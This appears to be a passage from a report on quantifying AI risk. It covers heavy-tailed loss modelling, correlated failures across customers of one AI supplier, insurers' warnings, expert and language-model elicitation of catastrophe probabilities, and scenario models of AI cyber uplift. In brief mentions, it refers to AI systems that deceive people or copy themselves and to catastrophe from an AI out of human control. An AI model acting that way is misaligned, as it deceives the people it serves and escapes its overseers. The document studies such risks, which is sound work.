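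Perrier calls this a toy model, and it shouldn't serve as evidence about real warehouses. It produces a heavier tail largely because rare severe failures were built into it. Anyone reusing the copula version should also fix two problems. Its mean without AI, 12.97, is close to the sum of an average forecast error of zero, 10 units of picking time and 3.1 units of delivery time, so the totals seem to mix percentages with time. A forecast error of −30% would then cancel a delay of 30 units. The "extreme" forecast errors also average only 3.7%, while the ordinary AI errors average about 8% in absolute size, so the supposed outliers make the forecasts better. Converting every stage to money before adding would have exposed both problems.

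The pattern Perrier assumes, a better average with a worse tail, has some theoretical support. Hatmi (2026), in *The Flattening*, argues that it applies to whole organisations, because employees who defer to an AI system even when it is wrong all make its mistakes at the same time.

### When borrowing is justified

Perrier suggests starting with the loss distribution from before AI, re-estimating its parameters as AI data come in, and then testing whether its shape still fits. One such test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the predicted and observed shares of losses below each amount and measures the largest gap between them.

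With small samples, this test often fails to reject a wrong distribution. The two Pareto distributions above differ most at $2 million, where 75% of losses are smaller if the index is 2 and 50% if it is 1. With 20 losses, the test rejects a distribution only if the observed gap is more than about 29 percentage points, which is larger than this 25-point difference. An analyst who borrowed an index of 2 when the true index was 1 would therefore often pass the test and underestimate the 1-in-1,000 loss by a factor of about 30.

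Rare failures are even harder to detect. If an AI picking system breaks down badly on 2% of days, there is a 36% chance that its first 50 days include no breakdown. If a borrowed distribution fits those days well, that justifies using it for ordinary delays but not for the rare, severe ones in its tail.

So the case for borrowing depends partly on how the losses arise. For the twenty lenders of the earlier examples, the record of ordinary cloud outages is a reasonable match for days when the shared model is unavailable, since the cause is similar and staff notice at once. It is a poor match for days when the model keeps running but misreads income data, because those losses grow until somebody discovers the fault, which could take months. The analyst also has to ask whether the original losses were as correlated as the new ones will be. For example, human pickers in different warehouses perform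 badly at different times, but a faulty update to the systems that replace them can reach every warehouse overnight.

Predicting the next quarter's losses from the borrowed distribution before they happen is a stricter check than a test of fit, because the analyst can't adjust the distribution after seeing the losses. It still provides little evidence about the far tail.

### One supplier, many claims

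The Poisson draw in step 1 assumes that events are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays an average of $10 million a year, and more than $18 million in fewer than 1% of years.

Now suppose 400 of these companies use a model from the same supplier, and the model has a 1% chance per year of a failure that causes all 400 to claim. If the chance of an ordinary claim is 0.6%, the average payout is still about $10 million a year. But the insurer pays about $404 million in a year with such a failure and about $6 million in any other year. There is a 90% chance that a decade passes without the failure, and the insurer's managers would then probably conclude that they were charging too much.

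Selling more policies to similar customers doesn't remove this risk, just as adding agents that share a model didn't. By Xu and colleagues' formula for a common failure, the standard deviation of the average claim in this example can't fall below about $40,000 per policy, four times the average claim.

The simulation can account for this by first drawing whether the supplier fails and then drawing the individual claims. The insurer can find out how many customers use each supplier by asking them. The yearly chance that a supplier fails is much harder to estimate, for the reasons Nagaraj and Lee gave when they proposed measuring exposure instead.

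### What insurers report about accumulation

Insurers call it accumulation when one cause leads to many claims. Several firms published warnings about it in 2026. They know the business, but they also sell cover, advice or reinsurance, so they gain when companies take the risk seriously.

The University of St. Gallen and Zurich Insurance Group published a joint report on the subject on 23 November. According to the university's announcement, *AI Resilience* (2026), AI systems that look independent can share weaknesses, so failures could spread across entire industries. The report distinguishes dependence on one provider ("concentration") from similar errors in different providers' systems ("correlation"), according to Cueto's *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (2026). Correlated claims may appear gradually as complaints and lawsuits, with no outage to connect them.

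The report is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) states that the study does not measure how often systemic failures happen or what they cost. The study is therefore a source of scenarios, and the experiments on shared errors are much better evidence that the correlation exists. Zurich Insurance's *How to navigate a safe AI transformation* calls correlated failures, concentration and cascades "the most difficult to measure and potentially the most impactful" of AI risks. The joint report also suggests that especially large losses may need shared public and private schemes, like those for terrorism. That may well be right, but such schemes would also move the most expensive losses from insurers to taxpayers.

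Aon, which earns its money by arranging insurance and reinsurance, gave a similar but narrower warning about failures at major technology providers, reported in *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses* (Visavadia, 2026). *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* (Bolivar) reports that Gallagher Re, another reinsurance broker, expects flaws in widely used models to cause simultaneous losses that existing methods model poorly. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* adds that one failure could lead to claims under several types of policy at once. An insurer that simulates its cyber and professional liability policies separately would miss this overlap.

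*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed of these publications. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and the co-authors include staff of Aon, QBE and Generali, so the paper does not independently confirm the brokers' warnings. On exposure, it reports that three providers account for over 80% of deployments of the general models on which other AI products run. If the three were of equal size, a defect at one could reach more than a quarter of all deployments. Trout and colleagues also doubt that claims data will ever catch up with agents' abilities. The length of task that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, so last year's claims involve much weaker agents than those now in use.

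Accounts differ on how insurers are responding to AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes four policy measures to build up an American market for AI insurance. Trout and colleagues likewise see a growing number of exclusions, clauses that remove AI losses from a policy. But Cueto cites a Reuters report from August that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how existing cyber policies apply to AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market in which most insurers' policies don't mention AI.

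An exclusion is also ambiguous evidence, since an insurer may refuse a risk because it expects large losses or because it can't tell whether they will be large. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses from failures at the AI provider for now because they consider such losses uninsurable. In the example, this would protect insurers from the $404 million year but leave the 400 companies to pay for it.

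### A benchmark for size

The largest dollar figure in these publications comes from a scenario with no probability attached. Trout and colleagues write that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost economic output if it set off a slowdown, partly because insurers would suddenly withdraw cover. Their withdrawal of terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 froze construction projects and grounded aircraft.

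In 2024 a faulty update to security software disabled about 8.5 million devices around the world. AI played no part, but a bad update to a shared AI model would be the same kind of failure. If each affected device cost its owner between $100 and $1,000 in lost work and repairs, figures chosen only for illustration, the total loss would be between $0.85 billion and $8.5 billion. For the total to reach $100 billion, the average cost would have to be nearly $12,000 per device, so a loss of that size would require a much longer or more destructive failure.

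The probability of a $100 billion event depends almost entirely on the tail index. Suppose 100 AI events a year cost at least $1 million each. An event of $100 billion or more would then occur about once in 1,000 years if the index is 1, and about once in 100 million years if it is 2. An insurer could reasonably set aside capital in the first case and ignore the risk in the second, but the records available today are too short to distinguish between them.

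### Claim C in money

Claim C is that the costliest 5% of incidents account for more than half of the total loss. The severity ratings in the incident databases could not settle this because they don't convert into money, but the loss distributions show what the claim requires. With a Pareto distribution and an index above 1, the costliest 5% have a long-run share of

0.05^(1 − 1/α)

If losses follow a Pareto distribution, the largest 5% account for 22% of the total cost at a tail index of 2, 37% at 1.5, and more than half below about 1.3. If losses are lognormal, the largest 5% account for more than half when the 1-in-10 loss is more than about eight times the median. In the lognormal example above, the 1-in-10 loss is five times the median, and the largest 5% account for 35% of the total.

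Short records make the claim look false even when it is true. At an index of 1, the costliest 5% of losses account for a share of the total that approaches 100% as the record grows. In a record of 20 losses, however, that 5% is a single loss, which typically makes up only about 30% of the total. With 1,000 losses, the top 50 would typically account for more than 60%. The title of a 2026 article by the insurer Allianz, *AI Risk: Rising fast, but losses still lag behind*, suggests that even large insurers don't yet have records of that length.

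The result also depends on what counts as one incident. In the year when the shared supplier fails, a list of claims would contain about 404 losses of $1 million each, and the costliest 5% would account for 5% of the total. A list of incidents would contain about four losses of $1 million and one of $400 million, which would account for 99% of the total. In insurance contracts, an aggregation clause defines when several claims count as one event. Claim C concerns incidents, so a fair test needs the amounts paid for several hundred losses, grouped by common cause.

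## Expert estimates of catastrophic harm

When loss records are too short to estimate a probability, regulators and insurers can ask experts instead. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting probability estimates from several experts and combining them.

### How structured elicitation works

Suppose a regulator wants to know how likely it is that a faulty update to the shared model will disrupt ten or more of the twenty lenders next year. In an ordinary meeting, the most senior or most confident person can easily sway the rest. Structured elicitation reduces this influence because people commit to an answer before they hear anyone else's:

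1. The regulator defines the quantity precisely, for example "at least ten lenders each make 1,000 or more wrong loan decisions because of one update, between 1 January and 31 December".
2. Each expert privately gives a best estimate and a range, such as 2% with a range of 0.5% to 10%, and writes down the reasons.
3. A facilitator shows the experts all the estimates and reasons, usually without names.
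4. The experts revise their estimates in private. One may learn from the comments that the supplier tries out updates on a single lender first, and lower an estimate from 5% to 2%.
5. The facilitator combines the final estimates, using a rule that the regulator chose in advance.

In the Delphi method, which the American research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, experts exchange anonymous written reasons through a facilitator over two or more rounds and never meet. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites an estimate that a three-round study takes three to four months.

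In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts study the question and answer it alone, discuss their answers with each other, and then give a second private estimate. They don't have to agree. For a probability, each expert usually gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, the best estimate, and how sure they are that the range contains the truth. An expert might answer 1%, 10%, 4% and 80% sure. To compare this range with other experts' ranges, the analyst stretches it to a common confidence level, such as 90%, by multiplying the distances from the best estimate by 90/80, which gives about 0.6% to 10.8%.

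Neither procedure supplies missing data or corrects a mistake that all the experts picked up from the same source.

### The 2026 Delphi study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) applied the Delphi method to the 24 subdomains of the MIT risk repository. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom (79%) completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. To qualify, experts needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

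For each risk, the experts distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable harm that has no price, such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations add no further safeguards specific to AI, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they take cost-effective measures.

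Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five risks with the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
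| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can, for instance, deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse or accident. A 21.5% chance over five years is about 4.7% a year if the yearly chance is constant. Estimates for environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with mitigations, and no risk fell below 5%.

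Saeri and colleagues warn that these panel means summarise "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The intervals show how much the mean might change with a different sample of similar experts, so the range from 16.9% to 26.4% shouldn't be read as probably containing the true risk. A much larger panel would have a narrower interval even if all its members made the same mistake.

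MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* page describes a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" under most established risk frameworks. Saeri and colleagues make a similar statement, citing American dam safety guidelines. The comparison gives the AI figures slightly too much credit, because engineers can inspect a dam and look up how often similar dams have failed. The risk may well be intolerable, but an average of beliefs supports that conclusion less strongly than an engineering estimate would.

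The scale also puts very different harms on the same level. If two experts both answer 20%, one may be thinking of a pandemic that kills a million people and the other of $100 billion in fraud. The financial threshold is probably much easier to reach. Saeri and colleagues raised it from $10 billion after a pilot test because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. Losses of $20 billion a year would add up to $100 billion by 2030, and the published scale doesn't specify whether such gradual damage counts. It would therefore be wrong to report the result as a 10% chance of a million deaths from each of 18 risks.

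The study also can't settle claim D, that AI raises expected yearly cyber damage by a stated factor, because it combines cyberattacks with weapons and has no estimate for a world in which attackers lack AI. Vasco Grilo raised the more general problem in a comment on the study's announcement, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), asking how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would hardly change, the experts may have attributed to AI some dangers that would exist without it.

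### What the 18 risks imply together

It is tempting to combine the 18 figures into one. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of getting through the five years without any of these catastrophes would be

0.9^18 ≈ 15%

Each of these risks has a probability of at least 10%, so the chance that none occurs is at most 15%. Using the five published figures in the table and 10% for the other 13 risks lowers that limit to about 9%, which would make at least one catastrophe by September 2030 more than 90% likely.

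But one event could satisfy several definitions. Suppose a company rushes out a model to beat a competitor, and terrorists use it to make a biological weapon that kills two million people. This would count as a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, from weapons and arguably from competitive dynamics. If all 18 risks overlapped as much as possible, every catastrophe would also be one from dangerous capabilities, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5%.

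The panel's figures are compatible with the full range of possible joint probabilities for catastrophic outcomes. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the joint probability. They caution readers not to infer that the experts consider at least one catastrophe highly likely, and they expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated.

Disagreement among the experts complicates the calculation further. Suppose half of a panel gives each of 18 risks a 19% chance and the other half gives each a 1% chance, so the average for each risk is 10%. If both halves consider the risks independent, the pessimists see a 2% chance of no catastrophe and the optimists an 83% chance, which averages to 43%. Multiplying the panel's averages would have given 15%. Real opinions are unlikely to split this neatly, but Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe,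 so the same problem applies to their estimates.

Asking the panel for the probability of at least one AI catastrophe of any kind by September 2030 would have avoided most of this problem. The answer would also affect how strongly five years without a catastrophe would count against the panel's figures. If the risks are independent, such a period would be strong evidence that the figures were too high, but if the risks overlap completely, it would be weak evidence, because the figures themselves imply a 78.5% chance of no catastrophe.

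### Experts and superforecasters

An earlier exercise compared experts with people chosen for their forecasting record. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other global threats. The rest were "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate about events up to about two years ahead. The organisers offered money for persuading others as well as for good forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion below it include these median estimates:

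| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | about 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either group towards the other. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give them for pandemics and nuclear war, so each estimate may partly reflect a general sense of how dangerous the world is.

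These numbers are hard to compare with the Delphi results because a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths in the tournament, but 1 million deaths or a large financial loss in the Delphi study. Saeri and colleagues report that such tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. Their own highest figure, 21.5%, is about 60 times the top of that range, and nobody knows how much of the gap comes from the difference in definitions.

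They also describe their results as broadly consistent, within a factor of ten, with estimates from forecasting platforms, citing a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That question's death threshold is one-thousandth of the Delphi scale's, and its loss threshold is twice as high, so the agreement is weak support for their results.

Some of the tournament's short-term forecasts now have known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* assesses 38 of the 172 questions. Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters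 had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%.

This is a reason to distrust low estimates that depend on slow AI progress. It gives little support to the experts' 3%, because the four benchmarks all rose for similar reasons, which makes them closer to one observation than to four, and none of them measures harm. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were nearly equal in accuracy, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

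The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. So far, short-term accuracy has therefore not shown whose long-term estimates deserve more trust, which the organisers had hoped to learn.

### Selection and wording

A panel of specialists will probably be more worried than a random sample of AI researchers, because people who think a danger is negligible seldom spend two years studying it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this. They could track responses for 826 people invited directly or through colleagues, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others nominated themselves. The tournament had a similar problem. Commenters in an online discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute announcement point out that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement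 in which concern about AI is common. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Selection lets an organiser change the average estimate a lot just by choosing whom to invite, but it doesn't prove that the specialists are wrong. They may worry more because they know more, and a superforecaster who has read about AI for a few weeks could miss something important.

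Wording can matter even more. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 10 million, than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller among the tournament's participants, who had more experience with probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect would still be large. The Delphi experts had to divide 100 percentage points among five levels, which makes 1% or 5% easier to give as an answer than 1 in 10,000. This may have raised the lowest figures in particular. Asking half of a panel to answer in odds would be an easy way to test this.

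### How the averaging rule changes the result

Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The arithmetic mean is their sum divided by five, and the median is the middle estimate. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), so that 10% becomes 1/9. It then multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability.

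| Rule | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.9% |
| Median | 2% |

A report could therefore summarize the same five opinions as 2% or nearly 13%. The Delphi study reports arithmetic means and the tournament reports medians, which is another reason not to compare their figures directly. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can calculate the medians.

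Under the geometric rule, if new evidence triples every expert's odds, the combined odds triple too, as they should. The arithmetic mean doesn't have this property. It also barely changes when an expert answers 0.001% instead of 0.1%, although the first estimate is a hundred times smaller.

The geometric rule can give the wrong answer when the experts describe different possible worlds. Suppose the lenders' model comes from one of two suppliers, with equal probability. One supplier's model has a 50% chance of a major failure this year, and the other's has 0.1%. The overall chance of failure is the arithmetic mean, about 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3%, so an insurer who relied on it would charge far too little.

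The right rule depends on why the experts disagree. There is a good case for the geometric rule if each expert holds different evidence about the same question, but the arithmetic mean is better if one expert's view of the world is right and nobody knows whose. Disagreement about AI catastrophe looks more like the second case, because the tournament's groups barely changed their estimates after four months of exchanging arguments. The arithmetic mean is still sensitive to a single high answer, since a sixth expert who also said 50% would raise it from 12.6% to 18.9%. Publishing all the individual answers is safer than relying on either rule.

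The choice of average can change a risk estimate severalfold. In one survey, 42 people who follow the debate about AI risk estimated the probability of each of six steps leading to a catastrophe from an AI system out of human control. An analyst drew each step's probability at random from the respondents' answers, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of odds across the results was about 1.6%, and the arithmetic mean was about 9.6%.

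Drawing the steps separately assumes that a person's answer on one step is unrelated to their answers on the others. When the analyst kept each person's six answers together, the results rose to about 2.3% and 17.3%. Under the geometric rule, a single answer of 0% would also make the combined estimate zero, so the analyst changed such answers to 1%, which itself affects the result.

### Language models as stand-in experts

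Lorenz and Fritz tested whether language models could replace the human panel. They gave one model five roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer, and had it give estimates and reasons in each role. Another model summarised the answers without naming the roles, and the five "experts" then revised their estimates.

Most estimates of risk can't be checked against a known answer, so Lorenz and Fritz began with proxy tasks whose answers they knew. They used three benchmarks that measure how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks, hid one result at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the rest. Estimates by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true success rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by about 5 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers removed the names of the agents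 and benchmarks, most of the accuracy disappeared, so the models were using prior information about the agents.

The results are impressive, but the task differs from estimating the risk of a catastrophe. The panel saw many similar results and mostly had to place one more among them. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than all the others, so the panel had to extrapolate. Estimating the probability of a disaster that has never happened requires extreme extrapolation. An average error of 5 percentage points is also small when the true rate is 40%, but an estimate of 5% for a risk of 1 in 1,000 would be 50 times too high.

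The proxy tasks didn't test the revision of estimates either, because Lorenz and Fritz used only one round for them. The models' ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, so their stated uncertainty is less reliable than their best estimates.

The models' estimates were close to those of human experts on some questions but not others. Two groups of human experts estimated how often attackers with AI help would succeed in developing malware, and the groups' answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one group by only 5.0 points, and Claude's differed from the same group's by 12.8. On ransomware, the models' estimates roughly matched human medians for probabilities but not for counts, such as the number of attackers. For the contribution of melting ice sheets to sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming, both models'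 estimates were about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 from the human experts.

Some disagreement between the simulated experts and the humans came from the wording of the question. When asked about the size of ransom payments, most of the simulated experts started from 30% of $550,000, because the briefing listed a 30% payment rate next to the amount. The humans had estimated the amount among victims who pay. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1 stayed within 6% of the human median. Finding and correcting such a misunderstanding with a human panel could have taken weeks of extra work.

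Using one model for all five roles is the weakest part of the design. In the ransomware study, estimates by different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points at first and by only 0.5 after they had seen the summary. The same role on different models still differed by 4.4 points. The five roles are therefore much closer to one expert than to five, so their agreement shouldn't count as confirmation. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the spread in the first round and at disagreement between models instead. A panel of several models could also agree on a wrong answer, since the experiments on shared errors found that different models may share a bias.

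The method's main attraction is speed, because estimates can be updated without reconvening a panel. When Lorenz and Fritz added ice-sheet observations that had appeared after the human study, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. They propose using such estimates for the many inputs of a risk model, where an analyst can replace a doubtful value as soon as better evidence arrives.

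## Scenario models that combine the evidence into one estimate

Failure rates, loss data and expert judgements each cover only part of the path from an AI system to a loss. A scenario model splits that path into steps, quantifies each one and calculates the overall risk. Nuclear engineers have used such models since 1975, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, a study of reactor accidents. Critics disputed its numbers, and the commission rejected some of its findings in 1979. But the study had also found that apparently minor faults added more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had prepared for, and faults of that kind led to the Three Mile Island accident the same year. SaferAI, a research organisation that builds scenario models for AI, cites this history in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* as a reason to publish estimates while they are still rough.

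### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

A fault tree starts from an unwanted result and works back to its causes. Suppose the result is a day on which the model shared by the twenty lenders makes wrong loan decisions and nobody stops it. This requires both a fault and a failed check, a combination engineers call an AND gate. The fault can be either a bad update (2% a year) or a corrupted data feed (3% a year), which is an OR gate. The chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or 4.9% a year. Staff miss 10% of faults, so the chance of the unwanted result is about 0.5% a year.

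An event tree runs forwards from one starting event. If the supplier releases a bad update, a trial at a single lender might stop it. If the trial fails, staff might notice within an hour. With a 2% yearly chance of a bad update, a trial that stops 80% of them and staff who quickly notice 70% of the rest, the branches end like this:

| Outcome | Chance per year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The trial stops the update | 1.6% | None |
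| Staff notice within an hour | 0.28% | €5 million |
| Nobody notices for a day | 0.12% | €200 million |

Each row is one of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, and the expected loss is €254,000 a year.

Both trees become awkward when one condition affects several steps. A Bayesian network shows each event as a node and draws arrows from causes to effects, with a probability for every combination of causes. Say the supplier's team is rushed for 20% of its updates. A rushed team introduces a fault 10% of the time and misses it in testing 50% of the time, while an unhurried team does so 1% and 10% of the time. The chance that an update contains a fault that testing misses is then

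0.2 × 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.08%

Multiplying the average rates, 2.8% for faults and 18% for missed tests, would give only a 0.5% chance of a fault getting through. The network also gives the probability of a cause once the outcome is known. If a fault has got through, the chance that the team was rushed rises from 20% to 93%.

### SaferAI's six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's method. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies it to cyberattacks.

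1. Choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method can give 560 possibilities. The researchers kept nine, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They favoured attacks that were already common and dropped any where they expected AI to make little difference.
2. Split each scenario into parameters. Yearly damage is the number of attackers, times attempts per attacker, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success. The chance of success breaks down further into as many as 14 steps, which come from a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.
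3. Estimate the baseline without AI. The figures come from case studies, security companies and government agencies, mostly from before attackers used AI widely. An expert reviewed each model. To test this safeguard, the researchers gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three.
4. Pick indicators of what AI can do. From more than 20 benchmarks, they chose Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws.
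5. Map the indicators to uplift. Experts answer questions of the form "if this is the hardest task the AI can solve, what is the value of this parameter?" Five levels of difficulty and ten parameters make 50 answers per expert.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's ranges and multiplies them. This keeps an optimist's answers together instead of mixing them with a pessimist's.

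For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, the simulation uses a distribution whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6

An expert who answers 10, 20 and 90 attackers therefore contributes an average of 30, well above the best guess of 20.

Step 5 is the bottleneck because estimating one scenario with nine human experts took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in five invented expert roles, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values.

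### How small improvements multiply

If an attack needs five steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds 0.5^5, or 3.1%, of the time. If AI raises the success rate of each step to 60%, the whole attack succeeds 7.8% of the time, or 2.5 times as often, because the gains multiply across steps. If AI also brings in 20% more attackers and each makes 50% more attempts, expected damage rises to about 4.5 times its original level.

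These figures assume that the steps are independent. In a second case, half the attackers are skilled and have an 80% chance of passing each step, while the other half are unskilled and have a 20% chance. The average at each step is still 50%, but the skilled attackers pass all five steps far more often. The table compares these two cases with an extreme one in which an attacker who passes the first step always passes the rest. AI adds ten percentage points per step in every case.

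| Relation between steps | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.1% | 7.8% | 2.5 |
| Half the attackers skilled | 16.4% | 29.6% | 1.8 |
| All succeed or fail together | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |

Assuming independence here understates the risk and overstates how much AI changes it. But if an early success alerts the defenders, later steps become harder and the true risk is below 3.1%.

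SaferAI deals with part of this problem by asking experts how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one did. In the case with skilled and unskilled attackers, the correct answers would be 50%, 68%, 76%, 79% and 80%, which multiply to 16.4%. If an expert overlooks the condition and answers 50% for all five steps, the result is again 3.1%.

The four main parameters have no such protection. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more attackers would probably try if success became more likely, and that their models omit this effect. If attempts rose in proportion to the success rate, the 2.5-fold increase in the first row would become a sixfold increase in damage.

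### Results on claim D

Claim D is that AI raises a group's expected yearly cyber damage by at least a stated factor F. In seven of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues estimate more damage with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. Their estimates are higher still for a hypothetical AI system that solves every task in both benchmarks. No single parameter accounts for the increases across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

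The finding that risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios partly reflects how they were chosen, because the researchers left out scenarios in which they expected little uplift. The two decreases, for espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, are also doubtful. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average by itself. If the range of 10 to 90 attackers shrinks to 15 to 25, the average falls from 30 to 20 even though the best guess stays the same.

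Phishing by amateurs showed the largest increase with late-2025 AI. Neither benchmark tests how well an AI system deceives people, so this estimate depends mostly on the simulated experts' general ideas about AI rather than on the indicators.

Only the scenario of ransomware against small firms has estimates from human experts. In that scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Multiplying the estimates compounded these differences, so the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'. If F is 2 or 3, the verdict on claim D could depend on which panel made the estimates.

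The models also assume that attackers have full use of the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't improve their protection. Both assumptions raise the estimated effect. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The estimates are also dated. In them, "best AI" meant a model that solved 55% of Cybench and another that solved 12.5% of BountyBench. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has since reported that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed both of its simulated networks, which no model had done before. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford that models saturate tests within months, even those meant to last. Once models solve every task, their scores can't rise any further, so more progress no longer changes the risk estimate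 based on those scores.

A second model covers worms, malicious programs that spread between computers on their own. For GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (July 2026), John Halstead and Luca Righetti surveyed a small group of cybersecurity experts and forecasters in 2025, before the release of Claude Mythos. The survey asked them to assume that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to produce attack code of the highest grade. Under that assumption, the median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

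That would put F between 2 and 5, but only for worms and only if the condition holds. A large increase in losses from one kind of attack can also produce a much smaller increase in a group's total. If ransomware causes 20% of a group's losses and AI quadruples it while everything else stays the same, the total rises by 60%, so claim D would be false for an F of 2. Both studies rest on judgement, so treating them as measurements would be too generous.

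 They make an F slightly above 1 likely, while the case for 2 or more is still conditional.

### Many narrow questions or one broad one

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* doubted that multiplying many narrow estimates beats asking experts directly for the yearly damage. Experts who answer the broad question can allow for effects that the formula omits. For example, profitable attacks attract more attackers, and heavy losses lead companies to spend more on defence or governments to step in. The commenter also argued that if experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, their disagreement is about the formula, which the organisers chose.

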